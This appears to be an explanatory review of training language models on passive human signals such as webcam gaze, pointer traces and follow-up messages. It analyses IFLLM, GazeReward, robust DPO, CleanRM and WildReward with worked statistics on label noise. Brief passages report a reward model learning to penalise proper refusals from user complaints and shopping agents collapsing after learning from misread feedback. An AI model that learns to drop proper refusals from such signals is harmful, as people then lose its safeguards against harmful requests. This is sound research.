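Chang and colleagues recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They first accepted only workers with the site's "master" status, but later also admitted people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. Workers chose from topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well, then had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation.

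In the main version of the task, two of four models (DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) answered side by side. Workers had to fill in a form below the answers, rating the quality and choosing the answer they preferred, before they could ask another question.

Of the 83 workers, 39 had too little gaze data on the answers or had viewed too little of the text, by the researchers' thresholds. Chang and colleagues then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people and 9.4% of the tasks. This left 59 workers and 1,336 questions, of which 695 had two answers to compare. The filtering makes the data cleaner, but the remaining workers are probably more attentive than the average chatbot user.

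The final version of the random forest that predicted the preferred answer had 100 decision trees. Each tree applied at most five yes-or-no tests in a row to a pair of answers, such as whether the reader had spent at least ten seconds longer on the left answer. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, so the trees' mistakes partly cancel out when their votes are combined. A forest can also learn that a feature matters only in some circumstances, and this one relied much more on gaze when the answers were short.

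Chang and colleagues tested the forest on the 695 pairs with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the pairs and predicting the rest until every pair had a prediction. With all features, 60.7% of the predictions were correct. They then kept only the 50 features that were most important in a forest trained on the full dataset, which raised the accuracy to 64.2%. Accuracy was 62.7% without gaze and 60.9% without the pointer. People tended to prefer the answer they had spent more time on and read further into.

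The text alone predicted preferences poorly. Small language models trained on the same pairs reached about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on them, reached 53%. The four chatbots rarely made mistakes that a reader new to the topic would notice, so preferences depended on subtler differences. The trained text models also had only about 556 training pairs in each round, and Chang and colleagues did not include a reward model trained on a large public preference dataset. The comparison shows that reading behaviour adds information in a small dataset, but not how much it would add to the best available reward model.

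An accuracy of 64.2% means about 446 correct predictions out of 695, compared with 386 for the text model. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about ±3.6 percentage points, even if every comparison is independent. Adding gaze to the pointer data gained about ten correct pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

Chang and colleagues also tested showing one answer at a time, as most chatbots do. The forest predicted whether a worker preferred the current answer or the previous one with 62.9% accuracy, on only 248 examples. It explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings of single answers on a five-point scale. Workers differed in how generously they rated, and they seldom changed their rating within a conversation.

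### Training on the predicted labels

Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters: two older models, GPT2-XL and Pythia, and six newer ones from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on the chatbots' answers, then applied a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs where the classifier was confident.

Chang and colleagues also added a term that directly rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely. DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so a model can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further in likelihood. They saw this happen often, and the extra term solved it.

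Each model answered 300 questions before and after preference training, and the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored both answers from 1 to 10. The gain in the following table is the average change in score across all eight models, with a standard error of about 0.05 in every row. The last column gives the share of questions on which the judge preferred the answer given after training or the one given before.

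| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Gain | After / before preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' explicit choices | – | 0.11 | 49.5% / 46.3% |
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 | 49.4% / 45.5% |
| Random forest with gaze, no pointer | 60.9% | 0.11 | 48.7% / 46.7% |
| Random forest with pointer, no gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 | 53.5% / 42.0% |
| Random forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 | 50.1% / 45.9% |

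Chang and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the improvement in answers nearly tripled, but these results come from different models. The most accurate forest used both gaze and pointer, but training on its labels raised the score by only 0.19. That is 0.07 more than the gain from training on the text labels, with a standard error of about 0.08 for the difference. The near tripling, a gain of 0.35, came from the forest without gaze, which was slightly less accurate.

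The pointer labels' lead over the text labels, 0.22, is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come only from variation in the judge's scores. The standard errors describe only variation between answers, so measuring how much the gain varies between training runs would require several runs with different random starting points. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest with both signals fitted noise in the gaze data, and that this made long answers worse. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

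The pointer labels did much better than the workers' explicit choices, which is also strange, because the forest had learned to predict those choices and got 37% of them wrong. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to having to use ordinary DPO for the explicit choices, which came without a measure of confidence. But the text labels did have confidence weights, and they did no better than the explicit choices. The forest might also help by smoothing out individual tastes, because it learns from many readers. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training on both kinds of label with exactly the same method.

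Length does not seem to explain the gain. AI judges often favour longer answers, but the pointer labels made the answers about 11% shorter. The labels from gaze without the pointer shortened them by about as much but brought a gain of only 0.11, so brevity alone does not explain the larger gain.

### Problems with the test

Cross-validation overstates the forest's accuracy on new data because the 50 features were selected using the full dataset, including the pairs later used for testing. Among 100 features unrelated to preference, about five would have a correlation with the labels of 0.075 or more in either direction across 695 pairs, purely by chance. Selection on the full dataset tends to keep these features, whose chance correlations are partly based on the test pairs.

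The 60.7% for all features avoids this problem, and is about five points better than the text model rather than nearly nine. It may be slightly too low, since removing useless features can help a forest. Repeating the selection within each training set would give a fair estimate. The leak is a less likely explanation for the gain from the pointer labels. At most, it would have made the pointer labels more like the workers' explicit choices, which produced a gain of only 0.11.

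A second problem is that the same workers may appear in both the training and test data. Chang and colleagues say they divided the 695 questions into folds, but do not mention keeping each worker's data together. Since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, a random division would put most workers in both sets. The forest could then learn a worker's habits, such as always resting the pointer on the preferred side, which would not help it predict a new worker's preferences. Questions from the same conversation might also be split between the two sets. The same two chatbots answered throughout a conversation, so a worker who preferred one of them at the first question may well have preferred it at the second.

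The forest's predictions did not improve when Chang and colleagues added an input identifying the five most active workers, which is some evidence against a large effect. But a classifier can use workers' habits without such an input. Testing on workers excluded from the training data would show whether the method works on people who have never rated anything.

The act of rating may also have affected the data. The rating form was below the answers, so workers had to move the pointer away from the text to use it, and they may have looked back at the answer they were about to choose. The "total" features include this period, and the "reviewing" features exclude it only as far as the software estimated it correctly. Ordinary users have no form to fill in, so any accuracy that comes from movement towards the form would disappear in normal use.

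Even excluding that period perfectly wouldn't solve the whole problem, because workers knew while reading that they would have to choose. A better experiment would let people use the chatbot normally, ask a random few for their preference afterwards without warning, and use only the records from before the request.

Chang and colleagues mostly used a language model as the judge, but they also spent $270 on a human check. Two workers rated each answer that Llama 3.2 3B gave to 30 questions. When the model was trained on labels from gaze and pointer together, the workers scored its answer after training higher in 37% of cases and its answer before training higher in 15%. When it was trained on text labels, they scored the answer after training higher in 25% of cases and the answer before training higher in 32%. The workers found the answers of the model trained on gaze and pointer labels more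 relevant but slightly less informative.

This supports the use of reading behaviour, but it did not include the pointer-only labels, which produced the largest gain. It also seems to conflict with the AI judge's scores for the same Llama model. Over all 300 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's scores showed a larger gain from the text labels (0.54) than from the gaze and pointer labels (0.38). Either the 30 questions were unrepresentative, or people and the AI judge apply different criteria.

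Chang and colleagues argue that the judge is valid because it agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another. That is a low bar, since the correlation between two workers' overall scores was 0.25 for one trained model and 0.35 for the other. Their tables also contradict each other on the average change that workers saw in the text-trained model. One gives −0.41 for overall quality, and another gives −0.05 for overall quality and −0.41 for the direct comparison. The first table's figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the second table's figure for the direct comparison.

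### Better eye trackers, similar accuracy

Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided two of these problems. They showed 30 people a text prompt and two AI-generated images, and asked them to pick one with the arrow keys and say how confident they were. Each person made 60 choices, for a total of 1,800 trials, while an eye tracker took 250 measurements per second. The image positions were random, and the cross-validation kept each participant's trials together, so the classifier was always tested on people who were not in its training data.

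The classifier predicted the choice with 75.1% accuracy using all the features. The last fixation alone, meaning the last place the eyes rested before the key press, gave 76%. Until about a second before the decision, people divided their attention almost equally between the images. Their gaze then shifted towards the one they were about to choose, and they were looking at it about 80% of the time when they pressed the key.

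Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. It makes the concern about IFLLM's rating form more serious, because gaze can carry a lot of information while someone is choosing, and a person who reads a chatbot's answer and closes the window doesn't make such a choice.

Without the last fixation, accuracy fell to 67.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.2% to 74.0%. The remaining signal is real but weak. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13 seconds, a difference that would span fewer than two records at IFLLM's recording rate. Even a laboratory tracker reached only about 68%, although images and text are too different for a direct comparison with the webcam results.

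Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to train reward models on gaze without explicit labels. They see more promise in using gaze to judge how reliable an explicit label is. People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times per second when they were unsure, compared with 0.31 when they were confident. The number of switches predicted whether a choice was confident with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common category. A developer could give less weight to choices made after a lot of switching, or ask a second person about them. This would improve explicit labels, but wouldn't produce labels from people who give none.

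For text, the closest laboratory study is *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025). It used a 60 Hz eye tracker to record 24 people as they read and rated pairs of answers from OASST1, a public collection. The answers in each pair appeared one after the other. The study divided its 360 prompts among eight groups of three people, and each person evaluated 30.

On 326 pairs, people spent more time per word on the rejected answer than on the preferred one. In IFLLM, a longer reading time predicted preference. Both findings can be true because IFLLM's features mostly measure time on the whole answer, and the preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer. For example, someone who spends 0.50 seconds per word on a preferred answer of 70 words and 0.55 seconds per word on a rejected one of 45 words spends 35 seconds on the preferred answer and about 25 on the rejected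 one. People may read more slowly when a sentence is hard to follow, and may spend longer in total on an answer that is worth finishing.

The difference per word was small, with a standardised effect size of 0.20. If the differences between pairs follow a bell curve, treating the answer read more slowly as the worse one would be right about 58% of the time. The preferences came from OASST1's original raters, not from the people whose eyes were tracked. The study therefore shows that bad answers tend to slow readers down, but not that a particular reader's pace indicates that reader's own opinion.

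### Gaze predictions without a reader

Several projects that report gains from gaze data did not record anyone reading the answers. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) presents GazeReward, a reward model that receives artificial gaze data. A separate model, trained on older recordings of people reading ordinary texts, predicts how long a typical reader would look at each word in an answer. Some versions also predict other measures, such as the length of the first fixation. A small neural network converts these predictions into the same format as the language model's representation of the text, and the reward model processes the two together.

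On OASST1, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% with the best version based on Llama 3 8B. On another collection, HelpSteer2, the best version raised it from 53.3% to 62.4%. These are larger improvements than many sensors achieve, but they can't come from a person's reaction. The artificial gaze g is calculated from the text alone, so it cannot contain anything about the preference that the text does not:

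P(preferred | text, g) = P(preferred | text)

A model that already extracted everything relevant from the text would gain nothing from the predicted gaze features, g. A real model with only a few thousand training examples can still benefit, because the gaze predictor has learned from other data which words tend to hold people's attention. GazeReward is therefore better understood as a way to help a model use the text. The published comparison is with a model that gets no additional features, so it doesn't show whether gaze specifically matters. A control model that received other information about each word, such as its length and how common it is, could help test this.

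The test sets were also small. OASST1's had 416 pairs, so an improvement of six points is about 25 pairs, and the best result is the highest of several combinations. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the largest reported relative improvement is 46.9%, from 41.2% to 60.5% accuracy, for a version based on Mistral 7B. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so much of that improvement only made up for a baseline that was worse than chance.

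The laboratory recordings in OASST-ETC give another reason for caution. The researchers ran the same answers through one of the two gaze predictors that GazeReward uses. Across all pairs, the artificial data reproduced some of the differences between preferred and rejected answers. On the 107 pairs where participants agreed, the real gaze data showed significant differences on all three measures, while the artificial data showed none. The predictor seems to have missed part of what distinguishes a bad answer for a person.

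Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, improved on GazeReward without any new readers. People take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and when they read from left to right, they take in more on the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. A neighbour at a distance of d words or word fragments gets a weight proportional to

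exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The model learns separate left and right values for the spread σ during training. On OASST1, this raised accuracy from 68.4–70.3% to 71.2–74.8%, depending on the model and how it combined gaze with text. The learned spread was usually wider on the right, as in human readers. The improvement came from processing the same artificial data differently, which fits the view that these methods describe the text better rather than provide evidence of what somebody thought of it.

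Modelled gaze can also change how a reward is distributed within an answer. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score, which doesn't show which words contributed to it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tried using gaze both as an input to the reward model and as a guide for spreading the reward over individual words or word fragments. They report that training converged faster and that performance stayed the same or improved slightly. This could reduce the computation RLHF needs, but it would still depend on people stating their preferences.

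## Random error: how much a noisy reaction is worth

The best labels in IFLLM were right 64% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Whether collecting more labels can make up for that depends on the kind of error. Random error averages out over many reactions because it makes the machine's behaviour look better as often as worse, but systematic error stays in the average because it consistently shifts the labels in one direction.

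Suppose a developer averages n independent reactions to the same behaviour. The expected squared error of that average is

b² + σ²/n

Here b is the systematic error and σ² is the variance of the random error in a single reaction. With 100 times as many reactions, the typical random error falls to a tenth of its size, but b doesn't change.

### Where random error comes from

A webcam's estimate of where a reader is looking may be off by several lines. These errors average out if the estimates are too high as often as too low. But if the reader leans back after calibration and every later estimate is too low, averaging over the session won't remove the error.

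People also react to things that have nothing to do with the machine, like a phone call. These reactions add only noise as long as they happen equally often during good and bad answers. If the phone rings mostly in the evening, when people also ask harder questions, the annoyance will count against the answers to those questions.

The same person may also frown at a mistake one day and shrug at it the next. Gaze is irregular even during reading. When Chang and colleagues plotted ten randomly chosen sessions from IFLLM, the gaze kept jumping back and forth, and the traces differed sharply from one another.

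A developer can sometimes turn a systematic error into a random one. Readers in IFLLM read the left answer faster than the right one, which would be a problem if one chatbot always answered on the left. The website randomly assigned each chatbot to the left or right, so across many pairs the habit favours no chatbot.

### Which event caused the frown

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which event caused a late reaction. Take a household robot and its owner:

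| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The robot puts a cup in the cupboard |
| 1.0 s | The robot slams the cupboard door |
| 2.5 s | The owner frowns |

The delay was 2.5 seconds if the owner disliked where the cup went, and 1.5 seconds if the owner disliked the noise of the door. If this owner's frowns are twice as likely to come after 1.5 seconds as after 2.5, and both events were equally likely to annoy, there is a one-third chance that the cup caused the frown and a two-thirds chance that the door did. If a frown counts as −1, the cup gets −0.33 and the door −0.67.

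TAMER, the older method behind DQN-TAMER, divides each reaction among recent time steps in this way, using a curve for the probability of each delay. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used a gamma curve for spoken feedback, which gave very little credit to older steps. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the best choice of curve unclear and notes that many researchers use a flat one that ends at the average human reaction time.

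More data can separate the cup from the door if the robot sometimes shelves a cup without the door slamming, but the result depends on the method. One method gives every event its share of each reaction and averages the shares. The cup then gets −0.33 whenever the door slams, so if that happens half the time, its average settles near −0.17 even though nobody minded the cup. The other method predicts a score for each event and adjusts the predictions until their weighted sum matches each reaction. Because nobody frowns when the door doesn't slam, the cup's score moves towards zero and the door's becomes more negative. Neither method can separate the two if the door always slams one second after the cup goes in.

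EMPATHIC avoided having to work out which event caused a reaction by reading the face in a fixed window after each event, so two events close together would be matched to the same frown. Matching a reaction to a chatbot's answer is easier, since a reader usually has only one or two answers on screen, but it's harder to tell which sentence caused the reaction.

### The exchange rate between noisy and clean labels

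Write a clean label y as +1 or −1. A noisy label has the opposite sign with probability e, the flip rate, so its average value is

(1 − e)y − ey = (1 − 2e)y

If each label has a probability e of being flipped, the errors multiply the signal by 1 − 2e. When opinion is split almost evenly, flips barely change how much a single label varies, so the developer has to detect a smaller signal in about the same amount of scatter. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of labels, each noisy label carries about (1 − 2e)² of the information in a clean one, provided that the errors are independent and equally likely for both label values.

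For example, suppose 55% of readers prefer a shorter style of answer. Clean labels would show 55%, but labels that are right 64% of the time would show only 51.4%. It takes about 400 clean labels or 5,100 noisy ones to put the measured preference two standard errors above an even split.

| Accuracy | Flip rate e | (1 − 2e)² | Noisy labels worth one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
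| 85% | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64% | 0.36 | 0.078 | 13 |
| 60.7% | 0.393 | 0.046 | 22 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.01 | 100 |

The 64% and 60.7% rows are for IFLLM's random forest with selected features and with all features, respectively. The drop of about three points raises the exchange rate from 13 to 22, so the flaw in how Chang and colleagues selected the features matters more than it may seem.

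The exchange rate applies to averages over many labels and doesn't guarantee that 13 labels will show which of two particular answers is better. A majority of 13 independent labels, each right 64% of the time, is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 93%.

Shared errors remove this gain. If all 25 readers spend longer on the worse answer because it overflows the window, they make the same mistake, and their majority is no more reliable than one of them. Partly shared errors do part of the damage. When any two errors have a correlation of ρ, n labels are worth only

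n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 25 labels are worth about 7, and even a million are worth less than 10. At 64% accuracy, that is never enough to equal one clean label.

Explicit labels are noisy too. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says that more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of the labels in one public dataset and 20% in another, choosing those that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and DPO then produced better models.

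Errors in the explicit choices could make passive labels look worse than they are. Suppose that a fifth of the workers' explicit choices in IFLLM were wrong, and that the forest's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. A forest that agreed with 64% of the choices would then be right about 73% of the time, and two of its labels would be worth more than one explicit choice. Assuming unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because a hurried reader may skim the better answer and then choose the wrong one.

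### Getting more out of each label

The simplest way to reduce random error is to pool reactions from many people. This assumes that their errors are independent and that they want the same thing. If 60% of readers like short answers and 40% like long ones, pooling finds the majority's preference and treats the minority's as noise.

Calibrating to the individual allows for different tastes and habits. A system could learn, for example, that one person frowns whenever they concentrate. But it needs explicit ratings from that person, and it has to assume that the habit lasts. Very few users will ever give 25 ratings, and even with that many, the estimated accuracy of one person's labels has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a useful 64% from a useless 50%.

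Discarding uncertain labels can help a great deal if the classifier's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. For example, 100 labels with an average accuracy of 64% are worth about 8 clean ones when they all count equally. If the classifier is right 74% of the time on the 50 it is most confident about and 54% on the rest, the confident half alone is worth about 11.5 clean labels, and the other half about 0.3. The risk is that the discarded reactions come disproportionately from certain people or certain kinds of answer.

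A few explicit labels can give a rough estimate of how noisy the passive ones are, if the people who rate resemble the people who don't. With 200 ratings and a measured accuracy of 64%, the 95% margin of error is nearly 7 points either way, so one clean label could be worth anywhere from about 6 to 47 passive labels.

### Correcting the training loss

Developers can also build the flip rate into training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference pair has the same known probability ε of carrying a reversed label. Their loss for one pair is

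loss = [(1 − ε) L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(y⁺, y⁻) is the ordinary DPO loss, which assumes the recorded label is right, and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the same loss with the label reversed. The subtraction offsets the expected effect of wrong labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the scale, because the flips shrank the signal by that factor.

Suppose the ordinary loss is 0.51 with the true label and 0.92 with the reversed one, and ε is 0.36. The corrected loss is −0.01 when the recorded label is right and 1.44 when it is wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.64 and 0.36, these average 0.51, the loss a clean label would give. The correction removes the bias but makes individual values more scattered, so it can't recover lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same exchange rate as above, with robust DPO needing about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels.

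The researchers tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88. By the exchange rate, the 10,000 noisy pairs were worth only 400 clean ones. That was evidently enough for such a simple task, especially since the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores. The robust method was also given the flip rate, which a developer working with real reactions would have to estimate.

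Chang and colleagues used robust DPO to give confident predictions more weight, but the published formula doesn't do that. If each pair has its own ε, the first training step is four times as large for a pair with ε = 0.4 as for one with ε = 0.1, because the correction scales up less certain labels. Either their version differs from the published formula or it doesn't emphasize confident pairs, so confidence weighting is a weaker explanation for why the pointer labels worked.

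A single flip rate is unrealistic anyway. People disagree more about ambiguous requests, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out, and reactions are seldom equally reliable in both directions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give each example two flip rates: μ, the probability that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the probability that a bad answer gets a good one. With good as 1 and bad as 0, they estimate the true label from the recorded label r as

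(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

In the earlier example, the owner smiles after 30% of good events and 15% of bad ones. If a smile counts as "good" and no smile as "bad", μ is 0.70 and ν is 0.15. The formula then scores each smile as 5.67 and each missing smile as −1. Good events average 0.30 × 5.67 − 0.70 = 1 and bad events average 0.15 × 5.67 − 0.85 = 0. These averages match the true values, but a single smile is still almost no use for judging one event.

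The noisy labels alone aren't enough to estimate the rates μ and ν, because a day without smiles could mean that the robot was clumsy or that its owner rarely smiles. So CleanRM also uses a small set of clean labels. A network estimates both rates for every noisy example, and the formula uses them to convert the recorded labels into estimates of the true ones. Optimal transport then matches the noisy examples to the clean ones with the least total mismatch, where a pair's mismatch is larger if the labels differ or the texts have little in common. Training adjusts the estimated rates to reduce this total.

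Pan and colleagues prove that their corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated flip rates are right, and report that it outperforms earlier methods. But their network estimates those rates only from the request and the answer. For a passive reaction, the flip rate also depends on the person, the room and the camera, so those would have to be inputs too.

### Whether volume makes up for noise

IFLLM is too small to show how much a noisy sensor reaction is worth, since its 695 pairs were equivalent to only about 55 clean pairs by the exchange rate between noisy and clean data. The large experiments use typed messages rather than sensor data.

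The most encouraging result comes from *WildReward*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026). They had a language model sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of chats, by how satisfied the user seemed. After dropping the unclear ones, they trained a reward model on about 186,000 examples. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, near the bottom of the 84.8–95.1% range for the conventional reward models they tested. On the hardest part of another benchmark, which checks whether length and style mislead a model, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. Its results generally improved with more data.

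The dataset still needed cleaning despite its size. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two models preferred the proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. These few hundred errors in the same direction probably did more harm than a much larger number of scattered errors would have.

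Other results are mixed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on raw WildChat conversations improved models on standard benchmarks without making them worse at other things. Liu and colleagues found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of complaints helped with short questions but not with long, complex ones. In a simulation in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-nano wrote feedback both as a casual user and as a professional reviewer. Training on the casual feedback raised accuracy on maths tests from 27% to 32.8%, and training on the reviewer's feedback raised it to 35.3%. All of these methods can use a written description of what was wrong, which a frown doesn't provide.

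*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how a few errors can ruin a system that keeps learning. A small language model did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and simulated users reacted in words. Each night, the shopping model trained on the attempts that a separate model judged, from those reactions, to have pleased the user. When it trained on attempts that had really succeeded, its test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

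With one version of the reaction reader, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts in which the user thanked the assistant for trying and left. These models almost stopped buying anything. More reactions didn't help, because each night's model produced the next day's attempts, so the models then learned almost entirely from failures.

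A stricter reader ignored reactions that didn't clearly show approval or disapproval. On recorded reactions that were neither praise nor acceptance, it cut mistaken approvals from 5.0% to 1.2%, but it also recognised fewer genuine acceptances (59% instead of 70%). Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, then fell to 9–22 by day 60, although their lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few lessons. Discarding doubtful labels therefore has a drawback that the arithmetic for a single batch doesn't include.

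Experiments with artificial noise fit the arithmetic better because the researchers make the errors independent. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising half the training labels, which flips roughly 25% of all labels, lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, and noise changed the labels of 33.6% of them. The results followed the same scaling trend slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that more samples would average out the noise.

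Studies disagree about how many wrong labels reinforcement learning can tolerate on problems with checkable answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answer keys in maths and science, but that Qwen on graph problems and Llama got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found clear damage at 50%, which existing corrections failed to repair. With entirely wrong answer keys, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for correctly formatted answers, so apparent robustness may mean that the model's improvement depended little on the labels. A wrong answer key also usually gives no reward to any answer the model is likely to produce, whereas a reversed preference rewards the worse answer.

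### The argument from cheapness

Cui and colleagues hoped that a robot could learn from reactions "at no cost to the human", and the argument for passive feedback builds on this hope. If reactions take people almost no effort, outnumber ratings by more than the exchange rate (the number of reactions worth one rating), and contain only random, independent errors, enough of them must be worth more than the few ratings people give.

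The claim about cost is fair for pointer logs, which a website can record without the user doing anything extra. It is weaker for gaze tracking, which needs regular calibration. Both still depend on some explicit judgements.

The developers at Google rated about 200 of 36,000 turns. For ratings of single answers, IFLLM's forest explained about 5% of the variation, which makes roughly 20 reactions worth one clean rating. If that rate held at Google, reactions to all 36,000 turns would be worth about 1,800 clean ratings, about nine times as many as the developers gave.

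The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend, because those turns came from 372 developers, about 97 each. If the errors in one developer's labels had a correlation of just 0.05, because of a restless hand or a badly placed window, each set of 97 would be worth about 17 independent labels, and the whole collection about 310 clean ratings. At a correlation of 0.1, the collection would be worth about 170, fewer than the 200 ratings the developers volunteered. Clustering would reduce the value of those ratings too, but by less if they came from many different people.

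Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Peng and colleagues found that, between training sets of equal size, the one with ten times as many users consistently produced the better reward model. Correlated errors within a user could explain this result, but so could the wider range of requests and tastes that more users bring.

Some shared errors are harmless because they cancel when a developer compares two answers that the same person read. A habit of frowning at everything cancels this way, but a tendency to frown more at long answers because the screen is small does not. Researchers could measure the correlation in IFLLM, which is public, by checking whether the forest's mistakes cluster by worker. Until someone does, the nine-fold advantage is an upper estimate.

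## Systematic error: what reactions leave out or distort

Systematic error, which more data does not remove, arises when a developer assumes that attention means approval, that an expression shows what someone feels, that one group's habits are everyone's, or that the people whose reactions a sensor recorded represent all users. Each of these assumptions is right often enough to be useful, so the exceptions are easy to miss.

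### From attention to approval

Readers in IFLLM tended to prefer the answer they spent more time on. But people read rejected OASST1 answers more slowly, which suggests that they also spend time on what confuses them.

A respectable average can hide such cases. Suppose 80% of answer pairs are easy to follow, and reading time points to the preferred answer in 70% of those. In the other 20%, one answer is confusing and people spend longer on it while they work out what it means, so reading time points to the preferred answer only 40% of the time. The average accuracy is

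0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

which happens to match the best forest in IFLLM. Now let 25 people read every pair independently, and take the majority. The majority is right for 98% of the easy pairs and 15% of the confusing ones. Average accuracy has risen to 82%, so the extra readers seem to have helped, but for the confusing pairs the share of wrong labels has gone from 60% to 85%. A model trained on those labels would learn to write the confusing answer. A developer could look for this by asking a sample of readers whether an answer confused them, and measuring accuracy separately for those who say yes.

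Where people look also depends on the layout. Readers of IFLLM's side-by-side answers gave most of their attention to the early text. Chang and colleagues report that readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand answer. Some of this difference may come from the webcam. A regression that penalises large weights pulls its estimates towards the average calibration point, which is near the middle of the screen. The end of a line in the left box and the start of a line in the right box are both on the side nearer the middle. Assigning the chatbots to sides at random doesn't help a developer who wants to know which sentence the reader liked.

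The length of an answer also affects what a trace means. People reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but in long answers they stayed near the beginning and moved on slowly. One of the forest's inputs, the furthest character reached, partly measures length, because it equals the number of characters in the answer for anyone who finishes it. The further people read, the more likely the forest was to predict that they preferred the answer, although the effect levelled off for those who had read very little or a great deal. Chang and colleagues attribute this to people finishing answers they like. A preference for long answers would produce much the same pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on pointer labels ended up writing shorter answers.

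In the classic demonstration, from 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tracked the eyes of students searching with Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. For some searches, the researchers secretly swapped those two results, and students still tended to click the top one, even when the second was more relevant.

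A click on the top result is partly a sign of trust in the ranking, so it makes sense to compare a clicked result with the results the user skipped above it, as Joachims did with click logs. The skipped results had better positions, so a user who clicks lower down probably has a good reason. Reading traces allow a similar comparison. If a reader spends longer on a short answer than on a long one, length can't explain the difference, though confusion still could.

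Explicit choices are biased too, and a reaction mapping that learns to predict them will also learn their biases. In the version of IFLLM that showed one answer at a time, workers preferred the current answer to the previous one 70% of the time. Chang and colleagues treat this as a bias and discarded enough of these cases to balance the two labels. Some of the preference may have been justified, because a later answer often responds to a more precise question. Balancing the labels doesn't identify which of the remaining choices came from habit.

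Even when people can't control a reaction, its strength is a poor guide to whether it is positive or negative. Researchers at Saarland University showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips while electrodes recorded the activity of the small muscles of the outer ear. Meyer reports in *Our ears reveal our feelings* that these muscles became more active as emotional arousal increased, whether the scene was pleasant or unpleasant.

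### From expression to feeling

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about how far to trust facial expressions as signs of a reaction's direction, with a smile taken as positive and a scowl as negative. One camp holds that a few emotions are hard-wired in the brain and appear on the face in the same way in every culture. The other camp, the constructionists, holds that the brain uses context and past experience to construct each emotion and its expression to suit the moment. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is one of the founders of the constructionist camp.

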